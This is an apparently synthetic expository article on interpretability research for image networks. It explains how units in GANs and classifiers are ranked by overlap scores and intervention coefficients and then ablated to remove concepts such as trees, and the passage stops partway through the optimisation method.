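# Removing visual concepts from neural networks by ablating units, and how the units are ranked

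## What a unit is and what it means to remove a visual concept

Removing a visual concept by ablating units is an experiment on a trained image network. A researcher looks for the parts of the network associated with one kind of object, such as trees, switches those parts off, and compares the output before and after. If the network generates pictures, the trees may disappear from them. If it classifies photographs, it may start to misclassify the kinds of scene it used to recognise partly by their trees.

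Some people remove concepts to learn how a network works, others to edit what it produces. GANpaint, an early demonstration, lets a user erase trees or add doors in generated pictures of buildings. It came from *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), whose project page explains that each button switches a set of 20 units on or off.

In this literature, a "concept" is a class of visible thing that somebody could mark in an image, such as a tree, a door or a window.

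### Units and feature maps

An image network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. The method began with convolutional networks, in which a layer repeats the same small calculation at every position of a grid. One example is Progressive GAN, an image generator that Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. For each picture, its fourth layer produces 512 grids of numbers, each 8 by 8. Each grid is a feature map, and the numbers in it are activations. The channel that produces a grid is a unit, so this layer has 512 units. Other papers call a unit a "channel", "filter" or "neuron".

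To compute one unit's value at one position on the grid, the layer takes the 3-by-3 neighbourhood of that position in all 512 maps of the previous layer, which gives 9 × 512 = 4,608 numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight specific to that unit, then adds up the products and a constant. If the sum is negative, the layer shrinks it to a fifth of its size. Finally, it rescales all 512 units' values at that position together, which keeps the signals from growing too large. Each unit uses its own 4,608 weights at all 64 positions, so its values differ between positions because the inputs differ. The layer's 512 units have about 2.4 million weights in total.

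The layer outputs 512 × 64 = 32,768 numbers. The church generator produces images of 256 by 256 pixels, so each cell of the grid corresponds to a patch of roughly 32 by 32 pixels, though the later layers spread its influence somewhat wider. Bau and colleagues report on the project page that in this generator's fourth layer, unit 365 draws trees, unit 43 domes, unit 14 grass and unit 276 towers. Ablating unit 365 means setting all 64 cells of its map to zero, leaving the other 511 maps unchanged, and running the remaining eleven layers on the result.

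### Classifiers and generators

A classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier called VGG-16, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer also has 512 units, with maps of 14 by 14. The network was trained with scene labels such as "airfield" and "hangar" and had no label for airplanes, but one of the 512 units responds mainly to them.

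A generator works in the opposite direction, turning a list of random numbers into a picture layer by layer. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator is trained alongside a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. Training uses the discriminator's judgments to improve the generator and involves no human labels. Developers discard the discriminator afterward.

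When a picture contains a tree and a "tree unit" is active, either one may therefore have caused the other. In a classifier, the tree in the photograph makes the unit respond, and the response may then affect the score for "park" or "ski resort". One can test the link from object to unit by editing the photograph and leaving the network unchanged. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) did this with an image-editing model. When they removed the volcano or the steam train from a scene and kept the rest, the activation of the unit they had labelled "volcano" or "steam train" fell to near zero. The test is less informative when the activation doesn't fall, because the label may be wrong or the editing model may have left the object in or added artefacts, as it sometimes did.

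A generator has no input photograph to edit, and its units take their values before any pixels exist, so a unit can affect the image only through later layers. Bau and colleagues (2020) give the example of a unit that is active wherever a kitchen generator draws lamp shades. The unit cannot be detecting the lamp shades, because they have not been drawn yet, so painting over the lamp in the finished picture would reveal nothing about the unit. The only useful experiment is to change the unit itself. The same is true when testing how a unit in a classifier affects the class score.

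### Information, correlation and cause

"The network has a tree unit" can mean three things that are easily confused: the layer contains information about trees, some unit correlates with trees, or some unit causes trees to appear.

The claim about information is the weakest, and for a generator it is trivially true. Let *z* be the random input, *r* the output of the fourth layer and *x* the picture. Then *r* = *h*(*z*), where *h* is the layers up to the fourth, and *x* = *f*(*r*), where *f* is the remaining layers. The later layers receive only *r*, so *r* must contain everything visible in the picture in some form. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) therefore conclude in *GAN Dissection* that the interesting question is how the layer encodes trees, not whether it does. Knowing that *r* contains the information doesn't show which of its 32,768 numbers to set to zero.

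Researchers usually test whether a classifier's activations contain some information by using a probe, a small separate model trained to predict that information from the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, advises using probes only to generate hypotheses, because the network may never use the information a probe finds.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and carries one vector (a token) per patch through its layers. They trained the model to count black shapes on a grid. They then tested whether a probe could read the count from the tokens, and separately whether copying tokens from the run on one image into the run on another changed the answer. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the object tokens with more than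 90% accuracy, yet swapping those tokens didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but a swap could change the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. The results show that neither property implies the other, but they come from one small model on toy images and are little evidence of how common such mismatches are.

A unit correlates with trees if its map tends to be high where the picture shows trees. A layer can lose such correlations without losing any information. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) rotated a layer of 256 units in a scene classifier, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. A rotation can be undone exactly, so the rotated layer supports the same classifications. But the number of distinct concepts that matched some single unit fell by 80%. This result is the main reason for thinking that individual units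 are worth ranking, because if any random mixture had matched concepts equally well, there would be nothing special about unit 365.

Still, a unit can correlate with trees without helping to draw them. The early layers of a generator may fix where a tree will go, and many units in the fourth layer will then be active at that spot, so all of them will correlate with trees. Some may help produce the tree, while others produce the sky between the branches or have little effect because later layers give them hardly any weight. Conversely, a generator can draw an object while a unit that predicts it is inactive. Bau and colleagues (2020) found a unit in their kitchen generator whose peak activation predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture will have a large window, but the generator also drew large windows with that unit inactive, presumably because other units can produce them.

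Only an intervention can test whether units cause a concept to appear. Bau and colleagues use two interventions in *GAN Dissection*. Ablation sets a group of units to zero, and insertion sets the same units to a high constant value at a chosen location. By their definition, a group of units causes trees, for example, if ablating it removes trees from the image and inserting it adds them. The definition applies to groups because objects tend to depend on more than one unit.

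Interventions can separate candidates that correlation or probing would fail to separate. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares groups of features, which are learned components of a model's activations, in an experiment on language models. Ablating the features that mattered to both a probe and the model flipped the model's output substantially more than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe, or the same number of random features.

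Intervening on a unit doesn't establish what job the unit does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. Its example is again from language models, where later components partly compensate for an ablated one, by an amount that varies with the input. The observed change therefore combines the unit's own contribution with the response of everything downstream. If ablating 20 units removes trees, the experiment shows that those units are causally relevant to trees, but not that they represent trees.

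The method began with correlation. In 2017 *Network Dissection* labelled the units of classifiers. Bau, Zhou and colleagues ran images with 1,197 marked concepts through each network and scored every unit by how well its active region outlined each concept, but they did not switch any units off. *GAN Dissection* labelled the units of generators in 2018 and also switched them off, and the 2020 paper applied both steps to classifiers and generators side by side. Switching units off had one clear precedent, in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015). Radford, Metz and Chintala tried to stop a bedroom generator from drawing windows. They drew 52 boxes around windows by hand, fitted a simple regression to find the feature maps that were active inside the boxes, and dropped all 200 maps with a positive weight. The generator mostly stopped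 drawing windows, though some turned into doors and mirrors and the picture quality fell.

### What counts as removal

In a generator, removing a concept means that the generated pictures contain fewer pixels of it. Researchers count these pixels with a segmentation model, a separate network that marks which pixels belong to which concept. When Bau and colleagues (2020) ablated the 20 units of the church generator that best matched trees, the number of tree pixels over 10,000 pictures dropped by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and where a tree had hidden part of a wall, the generator filled in wall and windows. Removal is thus a matter of degree, since a little under half the tree area was left in this case.

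In a classifier, removing a concept means lowering accuracy on the classes that need it, because a classifier produces no image from which the concept could disappear. It may not even have a label for the concept. VGG-16, for example, has no class "snow", so the loss of snow can only be observed through classes such as "ski resort". Bau and colleagues (2020) ablated the 20 units that mattered most for "ski resort", and the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The most important of these units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, so the experiment damages several concepts at once and is weaker evidence about any single concept than a count of missing tree pixels would be.

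Both experiments ablate units at run time, so the weights do not change, and the tree units work again as soon as the researcher stops overwriting their maps. Researchers can also make an ablation permanent without further training. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes two ways to do this when a concept has a known dimension to itself: set the weights into and out of that dimension to zero, or delete the dimension. The two are functionally equivalent, although, according to the paper, traces of the concept are likely to survive in the other dimensions.

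Unlearning, or retraining a model to forget, differs from ablation. It adjusts weights until the model no longer produces the concept, and the changes need not stay within a set of units chosen beforehand. The two methods can give different results for the same concept. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) zeroed the 14 neurons they had identified for "dog" in a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise step by step, and the model still drew dogs. They used fine-tuning instead, selecting neurons afresh at every step. The faster of their two variants takes 60 steps and 15 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with the 150,000 hours they list for training the whole model again.

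Unlearning may well be the better tool for someone who wants a model without dogs, but it is a poor test of what particular units do. Engineers who compress networks have long known that they can delete many units and recover the overall accuracy by retraining, after which the accuracy no longer shows what the missing units contributed. Run-time ablation can instead overstate a unit's contribution. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a song region disrupts singing at once because it upsets the circuits downstream, while a permanent lesion causes a deficit from which the birds recover. Zeroing a unit at run time seems closer to the sudden silencing, since later layers get input unlike anything in training, and part of the damage may come from that.

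### The steps in order

1. Choose a network, a concept and a layer. The layer matters a good deal. In AlexNet, an older classifier, human raters found 2 object units among the 57 interpretable ones in the first convolutional layer and 114 among 194 in the fifth, according to Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. In a Progressive GAN for living rooms, units that match objects cluster in layers 4 to 7, and from layer 10 on the units match materials, edges and colours.
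2. Rank the layer's units for that concept. The ranking can go by how well a unit's map overlaps the object, by how strongly the object depends on forcing units on and off, or, in a classifier, by how much accuracy falls without the unit.
3. Ablate the units at the top of the ranking. This requires a replacement value (usually zero), a region (the whole map or part of it) and a number of units.
4. Measure how much of the concept is left. Repeating the measurement with more and more units gives a removal curve.
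5. Measure what else changed, the collateral damage, and run the same measurements after ablating equally many units at random. Without this control, a drop in tree pixels might only mean that the generator copes badly with any loss of 20 units.
6. If the concept is still there, or if too much went with it, find out why. The ranking may have picked units that merely correlate with the object, other units may be able to draw it too, or the ablated units may also have served other objects.

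## Ranking units by how well they overlap the object

A unit that helps to draw trees should be active where the pictures show trees. The oldest ranking method scores each unit by how closely its active region matches the object's region. This score takes little computation and doesn't require switching off any units, but it measures only correlation.

### From pictures to a sorted list

Take the fourth layer of the church generator, with its 512 maps of 8 by 8. A researcher feeds the generator about a thousand random inputs and stores the 512 maps and the finished picture for each. A segmentation model then marks the tree pixels in every picture. Because the maps are much coarser than the pictures, the researcher enlarges each one to 256 by 256 by bilinear interpolation, which fills the new positions by blending the values of the nearest cells. A threshold then splits the enlarged map into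 active and inactive pixels. Each picture now has one mask for trees and one for the unit, and the score, intersection-over-union or IoU, compares them:

IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one mask)

Suppose the sample contains 2,000 tree pixels, the unit is active on 1,000 pixels, and 600 pixels are in both masks. Then 1,000 + 2,000 − 600 = 2,400 pixels are in at least one mask, and the IoU is 600/2,400 = 0.25. Precision, the share of active pixels that show a tree, is 600/1,000 = 60%. Recall, the share of tree pixels on which the unit is active, is 600/2,000 = 30%. IoU is low if either precision or recall is low.

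The counts are totals over the whole sample, so pictures without trees also affect the IoU. If the unit is also active on 400 pixels of a treeless picture, the denominator grows to 2,800 and the IoU falls to 0.21.

For a classifier, the researcher collects photographs instead of generating pictures. In *Network Dissection*, Zhou and colleagues used photographs in which people had outlined the concepts. People can't outline the concepts in every picture a generator might produce, so in *GAN Dissection* Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model, trained on outlined scene photographs, to outline them. They later used such a model for the classifier as well.

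Every unit now has a tree score, and sorting the scores gives the ranking. The 20 tree units that Bau and colleagues ablated in the church generator were the top 20 on such a list. IoU scores can also be used to label each unit with the concept for which it scores highest. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that a computer is certain to find the best individual concept because it can try every one in the vocabulary. Certainty is harder to get for combinations such as "water or river", because there are so many of them.

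MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind Network Dissection, has published a list of this kind for a layer of 256 units. Of these, 99 match some concept with an IoU of at least 0.04, and together they cover 61 concepts. Six units are labeled "tree", with IoUs from 0.04 to 0.06. The best car unit reaches 0.19 and the best mountain unit 0.14. Ablating 20 units for "tree" in this layer would mean including 14 that have another label or none.

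### Two rules for the threshold

The score depends heavily on the threshold, and the two main papers set it differently. In 2020 Bau and colleagues counted a unit as active on the 1% of positions, over all images, where its value is highest, so each unit has one threshold for all concepts. The earlier *GAN Dissection* fitted a separate threshold to each pair of unit and concept, choosing the one that maximised mutual information divided by joint entropy on images set aside for the purpose.

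For a randomly chosen pixel, we may be uncertain whether the unit is active there and whether the pixel shows a tree. The joint entropy is the total uncertainty about these two facts. The mutual information is the part they share, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The ratio is 0 if the masks are unrelated and 1 if each mask determines the other.

Here is an invented unit at two thresholds, in a sample where trees cover 20% of all pixels:

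| Active area | Precision | Recall | Information ratio | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pixels | 100% | 5% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 15% of pixels | 80% | 60% | 0.21 | 0.52 |

The 2018 rule would pick the lower of these two thresholds, at which the unit is active on 15% of pixels. The 2020 rule always uses the threshold in the first row. The same unit therefore scores 0.52 or 0.05 for trees, depending on the rule.

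Under the 1% rule, no unit can have an IoU above 0.05 with trees that cover 20% of the pixels. The unit is active on at most 1% of all pixels, so the two masks can share at most 1%. Their union is at least 20%, since the trees alone cover that much. In general, the IoU for a concept that covers a share *p* ≥ 0.01 of the pixels cannot exceed 0.01/*p*.

Fixing the active area also changes what the ranking measures. If a unit has precision *q*, the shared area is 0.01*q*, and

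IoU = 0.01*q* / (0.01 + *p* − 0.01*q*).

For a given concept, *p* is the same for every unit, so IoU depends only on *q* and rises with it. Sorting by IoU therefore gives the same order as sorting by precision. A unit whose strongest activations all fall on the tops of conifers will outrank one that covers every tree but has some of its strongest activations on hedges. Twenty units chosen this way might all pick out the same few kinds of tree. Ablating units ranked this way still removed about half the tree area in the church generator, so this may not be a serious defect in practice.

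A concept's size matters more when labeling a unit than when ranking units for one concept, because labeling compares the unit's intersection over union (IoU) across concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 1% of the sample's pixels, with 70% of those pixels on trees and 30% on doors. If trees cover 20% of the sample and doors cover 2%, the unit's IoU is 0.034 for trees and 0.11 for doors. The method labels it a door unit, although more than twice as many of its active pixels lie on trees.

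The ceiling on IoU may also partly explain why trees score lower than cars in MIT CSAIL's list. Trees usually fill more of a photograph than cars do, and Zhou and colleagues set their threshold even higher, at the top 0.5%, which roughly halves the ceiling for large concepts. A tree unit with an IoU of 0.06 could be about as precise as the car unit with 0.19.

The two papers' scores are not comparable either. *GAN Dissection* reports an IoU of 0.34 for a table unit in a dining-room generator and 0.29 for a sofa unit in a living-room generator. Under the 1% rule, a table unit could reach 0.34 only if tables covered less than 3% of the pixels.

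Some cut-off is necessary for saying that a unit "matches" a concept at all. Zhou and colleagues required an IoU above 0.04, and Bau and colleagues kept a 4% cut-off in 2020. With a 1% active area, the precision needed to reach 0.04 varies enormously:

- about 8% for a concept that covers 1% of the pixels
- about 23% for one that covers 5%
- about 81% for one that covers 20%

A concept that covers more than a quarter of the pixels can never reach the cut-off. Zhou and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of matching units but not the order of the networks they compared. This supports comparisons between networks, but not between large and small concepts.

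*GAN Dissection* requires an IoU above 0.05 and agreement between the two masks on more than 75% of pixels. The second condition is useful when the threshold is free. If trees cover 20% of all pixels, a unit that has nothing to do with trees but is active on half of all pixels would overlap the trees on 10% of pixels by chance. Its IoU would be 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, well above the cut-off. But the masks would agree on only half the pixels, so the unit would fail the second condition.

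A unit with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. The airplane unit in VGG-16 has an IoU of only 0.09, but when Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs, its peak activation alone distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (50% is chance). Ranking units for removal also doesn't require a minimum IoU, because the researcher takes as many units from the top as the experiment requires.

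The choice of the top 1% or 0.5% is somewhat arbitrary. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco lowered the threshold and found that some categories of label became more common and others rarer. They propose dividing each unit's activations into several ranges and labelling each range separately. They also recommend reporting precision (which they call "activation coverage") and recall ("detection accuracy") alongside IoU, which would show most of the effects above.

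### Which layer to rank

How well an overlap ranking works depends on the units in the layer, and object units are concentrated in different places in classifiers and generators. Bau and colleagues found that the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has units for 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, there are units for only 28 object classes but 25 parts, the most parts of any layer. In a Progressive GAN for kitchens, object units peak at the fifth of 15 convolutional layers, which has 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units.

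The difference makes sense because the two networks work in opposite directions. A classifier's last layers are closest to the scene label, and objects are good evidence for a scene. A generator's last layers are closest to the pixels, and its first layer is one step from random numbers. In the first layer of a living-room generator, Bau and colleagues found only two units that matched any object, both biased towards the ceiling.

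Resolution also matters when choosing a layer. The kitchen generator's fifth layer has 16-by-16 maps, which can outline objects more finely than the fourth layer's 8-by-8 maps. But Bau and colleagues used the fourth layer for the church experiments, and the table unit with an IoU of 0.34 is in the third layer of its generator. Researchers should probably score several layers before choosing one.

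In February 2025, *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* still described dissection as unexplored for diffusion models. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) treated a few unusually strong channels in diffusion transformers as masks of the main subject and scored them by IoU at each layer of five models. The layer where the subject's attributes emerge most clearly varied between models, which the paper attributes to differences in depth and training.

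How a network was trained also affects how many units are worth ranking. Zhou and colleagues found more distinct concepts in classifiers trained on scenes than in those trained on single objects, presumably because a scene contains many objects. Networks trained without human labels, for example by colouring in grey photographs, had many texture units but few object units. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units increased the number of concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 made no significant difference. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, reduced the number of concepts considerably.

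Even in a suitable layer, the number of units per object varies. Bau and colleagues counted 31 units for tables and table parts in the third layer of the dining-room generator, and 65 for sofas in the fourth layer of the living-room generator, each out of 512. A fixed list of 20 units would include most of the table units but fewer than a third of the sofa units.

### How far to trust the labels

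Bau and colleagues compared their method with human judgment on the fourth layer of the living-room generator. For each of the 512 units, five to nine people looked at the images that activated it most and described the highlighted active patches in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The method gave a confident label (an IoU above 0.05) to 154 of these 201, and 104 of those labels matched the word people had chosen. Most of the others were slightly more or less specific, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "curtain" for "window". A second group of people then rated the method's labels. For 149 of the 154, most raters accepted the label.

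The five rejected labels are not all errors by the method. People had seen only the top 20 images for each unit, while the method used 1,000. One unit was mostly active on sofas in the top 20 but on ceilings in the larger sample, so people called it a sofa unit and the method called it a ceiling unit. The larger sample seems the better guide for removing sofas from ordinary pictures.

The 96% figure is still generous, because it covers only 154 units that people already found easy to describe and that the method labelled with confidence. It leaves out the 311 units without a consensus. The test is also lenient. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that judging a label only by a unit's most active images cannot expose a label that is too general. If a unit responds to dogs and cats, all its top images show animals, so "animal" fits them as well as "pet"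 does. When they doubled the size of a concept by adding random images, this kind of score did not fall for any unit.

People were less satisfied with the labels in classifiers. For units that people had been able to describe, Zhou and colleagues asked raters whether a label described most of the unit's top image patches. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the method's labels received 71% positive votes on average, against 91% for labels written by people. The figures were 75% and 90% for object units, and 39% and 96% for texture units. In the first layer, the method's labels received only 37%. The two studies do not show that labels are better in generators, because these figures are average votes, while the 96% for generators is the share of labels that a majority accepted. But they do suggest that object labels are more trustworthy than texture labels.

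Part of the error comes from the segmentation model. The one that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 has a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on object parts and 54.2% on materials. These are averages over hundreds of classes, many of them rare, so the model may do much better on trees. Where it misses a tree, a unit that correctly covers the tree loses precision. If it consistently misses one kind of tree, units that specialise in that kind will rank lower. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the segmentation model's masks can even be worse than the masks being tested, in the case of a diffusion model's features late in the generation process.

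The segmentation model may also have no class for what a unit represents. In the living-room generator, 47 of the 201 units that people could describe received no confident label. One of them is active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed images, which the model had no class for. Such a unit can't appear in any ranking, however consistent it is, because there is no mask to compare it with.

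Open-vocabulary segmentation models partly remove this limitation because they accept any list of words and predict which pixels match each one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used one to label the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, and compared the results with labels based on human outlines. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges. In the highest range, the fit was no worse with the model's masks (average IoU 0.079) than with the human ones (0.070).

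The labels often changed, however. The two sets of masks led to the same concepts 86% of the time in the lowest range but only 56% in the highest, which is closest to what the top-1% rule keeps. Some disagreements were differences in wording ("CD player" and "video player"), while others were mistakes, such as vertical tanks labelled as arcade machines. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows, which were missing from the vocabulary. When La Rosa and Gilpin added an entry for them, the unit's IoU rose. The choice of word can therefore affect a ranking, because "tree", "conifer" and "foliage" would produce different masks and possibly different top 20s.

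The segmentation model can also make errors on images unlike those it was trained on, particularly with weaker generators. Bau and colleagues examined an older GAN trained on bedrooms and found that some units were most active in distorted pictures, where the segmentation model apparently detected "sky", "ground" and "building". To filter out such units, they took the 10,000 pictures out of 200,000 that activated each unit most and compared them with 50,000 real photographs using Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones. After they excluded every unit with an FID of 55 or more, the out-of-place concepts disappeared. The right cutoff depends on the kind of picture.

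The images can also be unsuitable for the network under study. La Rosa and Gilpin scored a bird-species classifier on general scene photographs because these came with outlines drawn by people. "Pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, were among the best-matched concepts in the highest activation range. Neither is relevant to telling birds apart, yet the score for "pool table" would pass every cut-off mentioned above.

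### Later overlap scores

IoU has performed fairly well compared with the alternatives. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores for judging whether a concept describes a unit. They first checked whether each score falls when the concept loses half its examples at random, and when it gains as many random examples as it already had. IoU was one of five that passed both. Then, on units with a known correct label, such as those in a classifier's final layer, they measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. IoU reached 0.81 and ordinary correlation 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

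They say the difference arises because a threshold discards information and no single threshold suits all units. Correlation uses the activations as they are. But a unit in the final layer gives only one value per image, so correlation may not also work better on activation maps, where position matters.

*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) replaces the activation map with a gradient map. It uses StyleGAN2, a later generator in which each channel has an adjustable number, its style parameter, that controls how strongly the channel's activation map varies. The gradient map shows how much each part of the picture would change if the channel's style parameter changed slightly. The paper compares this map with the region of each concept, both reduced to 32 by 32 cells.

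This method sets the threshold for each picture so that the channel's active area is exactly as large as the concept's region. This avoids the limit that the 1% rule puts on overlap scores, because a perfect channel can cover the whole region, whatever its size. It also makes precision and recall equal, so a channel can't rank high by precisely marking only a small part of the object.

The score is the number of shared cells divided by the square of the region's size. The size is squared to favour small regions, because a large overlap between two small masks indicates precise localisation. The effect is strong enough that a channel covering 10 of a mouth's 20 cells scores 10/400 = 0.025, while one covering 160 of 200 hair cells scores only 160/40,000 = 0.004. Within one picture, squaring doesn't affect the order of channels for the same region, but it does affect which region a channel is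 assigned to.

Wu and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 pictures. They kept a channel if it had the same best region in most of the pictures and its second most common best region came first at most half as often. In a face generator, 1,871 of 6,048 channels qualified, most of them for clothes (34.9%) or hair (21%). They found 421 such channels in a bedroom generator and 913 in a car generator. Nearly all were in the middle layers, as in Progressive GAN.

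For removal, the gradient map has the advantage of measuring a unit's effect on the picture, whereas an activation map only shows where the unit is active. But the gradient map measures the effect of a small change, which may be unrelated to whether the object is present. In the face generator, one ear channel controls whether the ear is visible, another controls its shape, and another controls whether it has an earring. All three would overlap the ear, but only the first is of much use for removing it.

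Overlap can also be computed without a segmentation model. *StyleFusion* (2021) describes a method by Collins and colleagues that groups positions in a StyleGAN layer with similar activations, treats the groups as regions, and measures how strongly each channel corresponds to each region. The method requires no list of concepts, but a person still has to look at the regions and identify which one is, for example, the hair.

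Each of these scores measures one unit at a time, so the top of a list may contain many units that do nearly the same thing. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022) used the method of Wu and colleagues to retrieve the top three channels for hair, mouth and clothing, and compared them with channels drawn from three different clusters of similar channels. The channels from different clusters gave more varied results, which the paper attributes to the overlap ranking ignoring similarity between channels. Variety is mainly an advantage for editing. In a removal experiment, highly ranked near-duplicates help if they can all draw the same tree, since leaving one active might leave the tree in place, but they are a drawback if they fill the 20 places while units for other kinds of tree stay active.

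## Ranking units by intervention coefficients

A unit's activation can overlap well with trees even if later layers make little use of it. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues therefore also ranked units by intervention. They gave each unit a coefficient from 0 to 1 for how strongly to intervene on it, adjusted all 512 coefficients together to maximize the effect on the object, and sorted the units by coefficient.

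### The average causal effect

Measuring the effect of a set of units takes two altered versions of each picture. Let *u* be the values of the chosen units at the chosen positions, *v* everything else in the layer, and *f* the layers that follow:

original picture = *f*(*u*, *v*)
ablated picture = *f*(0, *v*)
inserted picture = *f*(*k*, *v*)

Here *k* is a constant typical of the concept. A segmentation model then marks the trees in the altered pictures. The average causal effect (ACE) is the mean share marked as tree in pictures with the units inserted, minus the mean share in pictures with them ablated, over random inputs and positions.

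Researchers in causal inference use the same measure for medical trials, where it is the average outcome with a treatment minus the average outcome without it. A trial has to compare different patients because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. A generator can produce one picture with the units on and another with them off from the same random input, so each input serves as its own control. Averaging is still necessary because the effect varies from picture to picture.

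Bau and colleagues also divide by the concept's usual share of the picture, so that rare and common concepts can be compared. Here are two invented cases:

| | Trees | Doors |
|---|---|---|
| Usual share of pixels | 20% | 2% |
| Share with the units forced on | 50% | 6% |
| Share with the units forced off | 8% | 0.5% |
| Difference | 0.42 | 0.055 |
| Normalised ACE | 2.1 | 2.75 |

Before normalisation, the tree units seem to have nearly eight times the effect of the door units, but after normalisation the door units have the larger effect.

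The normalised ACE is the sum of a gain from insertion and a loss from ablation. For trees, insertion adds (50 − 20)/20 = 1.5 and ablation adds (20 − 8)/20 = 0.6. The ablation part can't exceed 1, because at that point all the object's pixels are gone. The insertion part can in principle reach 4 for trees and 49 for doors, at which point the object would fill the whole picture. So a set of units could have an ACE of 2.1 through insertion alone, without removing any trees. When Bau and colleagues report on ablations, they give only the portion of the object's pixels that disappears, which is the relevant measure for removal.

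The ceiling of 49 is theoretical. To evaluate insertion, Bau and colleagues force the units on at one uniformly sampled position of the feature map at a time. Many of these positions lie in sky or trees, where the church generator rarely produces a door, whatever the door units are set to. These failures count towards the average, so the ACE of door units also depends on how much of a typical picture is wall.

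### Why the search is over sets of units

The goal is to find the 20 units, out of 512, that best remove a concept when ablated together. Computing the ACE for each unit separately and sorting the results would be simplest, but it can miss units that matter. If two units can each produce a tree without the other, ablating either one alone changes nothing, so both end up at the bottom of the removal list.

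There are about 4.3 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. A computer that tested a billion sets per second would need roughly a billion times the age of the universe to test them all, and each test involves drawing and segmenting many pictures. Even testing every pair would take 130,816 experiments, and testing every triple would take more than 22 million.

A greedy search would be feasible, taking 10,050 tests to choose a set of 20 units. It picks the best single unit, then the unit that adds most to its effect, and so on. But it too can miss the pair of interchangeable units, because turning off either one has no effect until the other is off.

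The problem also arises outside image generators. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes its own search algorithm for finding sparse circuits, small sets of a network's components that do well on a task without the rest.

### How the coefficients are found

Bau and colleagues replace the choice between "in the set" and "out of the set" with a sliding scale. Unit number *i* gets a coefficient α*ᵢ*, and the two interventions become partial:

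partly ablated value = (1 − α*ᵢ*) × activation
partly inserted value = α*ᵢ* × *kᵢ* + (1 − α*ᵢ*) × activation

If a unit has an activation of 4, an insertion constant of 10 and a coefficient of 0.3, partial ablation lowers its activation to 2.8 and partial insertion raises it to 5.8. A coefficient of 1 gives full ablation or insertion, and a coefficient of 0 leaves the unit unchanged. Because a small change in any coefficient produces a small change in the picture, a program can work out which direction to move all 512 coefficients at once.

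**The insertion constant.** Each concept has its own list of insertion constants, one per unit. A unit's constant is its average activation across positions, weighted by how much of each position the concept covers. If a unit's activation is 6 at a position full of tree, 4 at one that is half tree and 1 at one without any, its constant for trees is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 1.5, or about 5.3. According to Bau and colleagues, setting all units at a position to their constants produces the concept there fairly reliably. The purpose of the optimisation is to identify which of the units are responsible.

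During the optimisation, each intervention applies to one position of the feature map. For a rare concept, most random positions are useless. If doors cover 2% of a church picture, only about 2% of random positions have a door to remove, and many of the rest could never have one. Bau and colleagues therefore draw half of the positions from places where the concept is present, and half from places where it is absent but would appear if all the units were set to their constants.

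Each unit's coefficient starts at its IoU with the concept divided by the highest IoU of any unit. The unit with the highest IoU starts at 1, and a unit with half that IoU starts at 0.5.

**The objective.** The program looks for coefficients that make

ACE(α) − λ‖α‖

as large as possible. Here ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, an L2 penalty, and λ sets how much it counts. Without the penalty, a unit with no effect on trees could keep whatever coefficient it started with.

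The program optimizes the coefficients by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, it draws a small batch of random inputs and positions, generates the altered pictures, and measures how much tree the segmentation model detects. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each coefficient, how much a slight increase would raise the objective. It moves every coefficient a little in the direction that improves the objective, then clamps the coefficients by resetting any above 1 to 1 and any below 0 to 0. The weights of the generator and the segmentation model never change.

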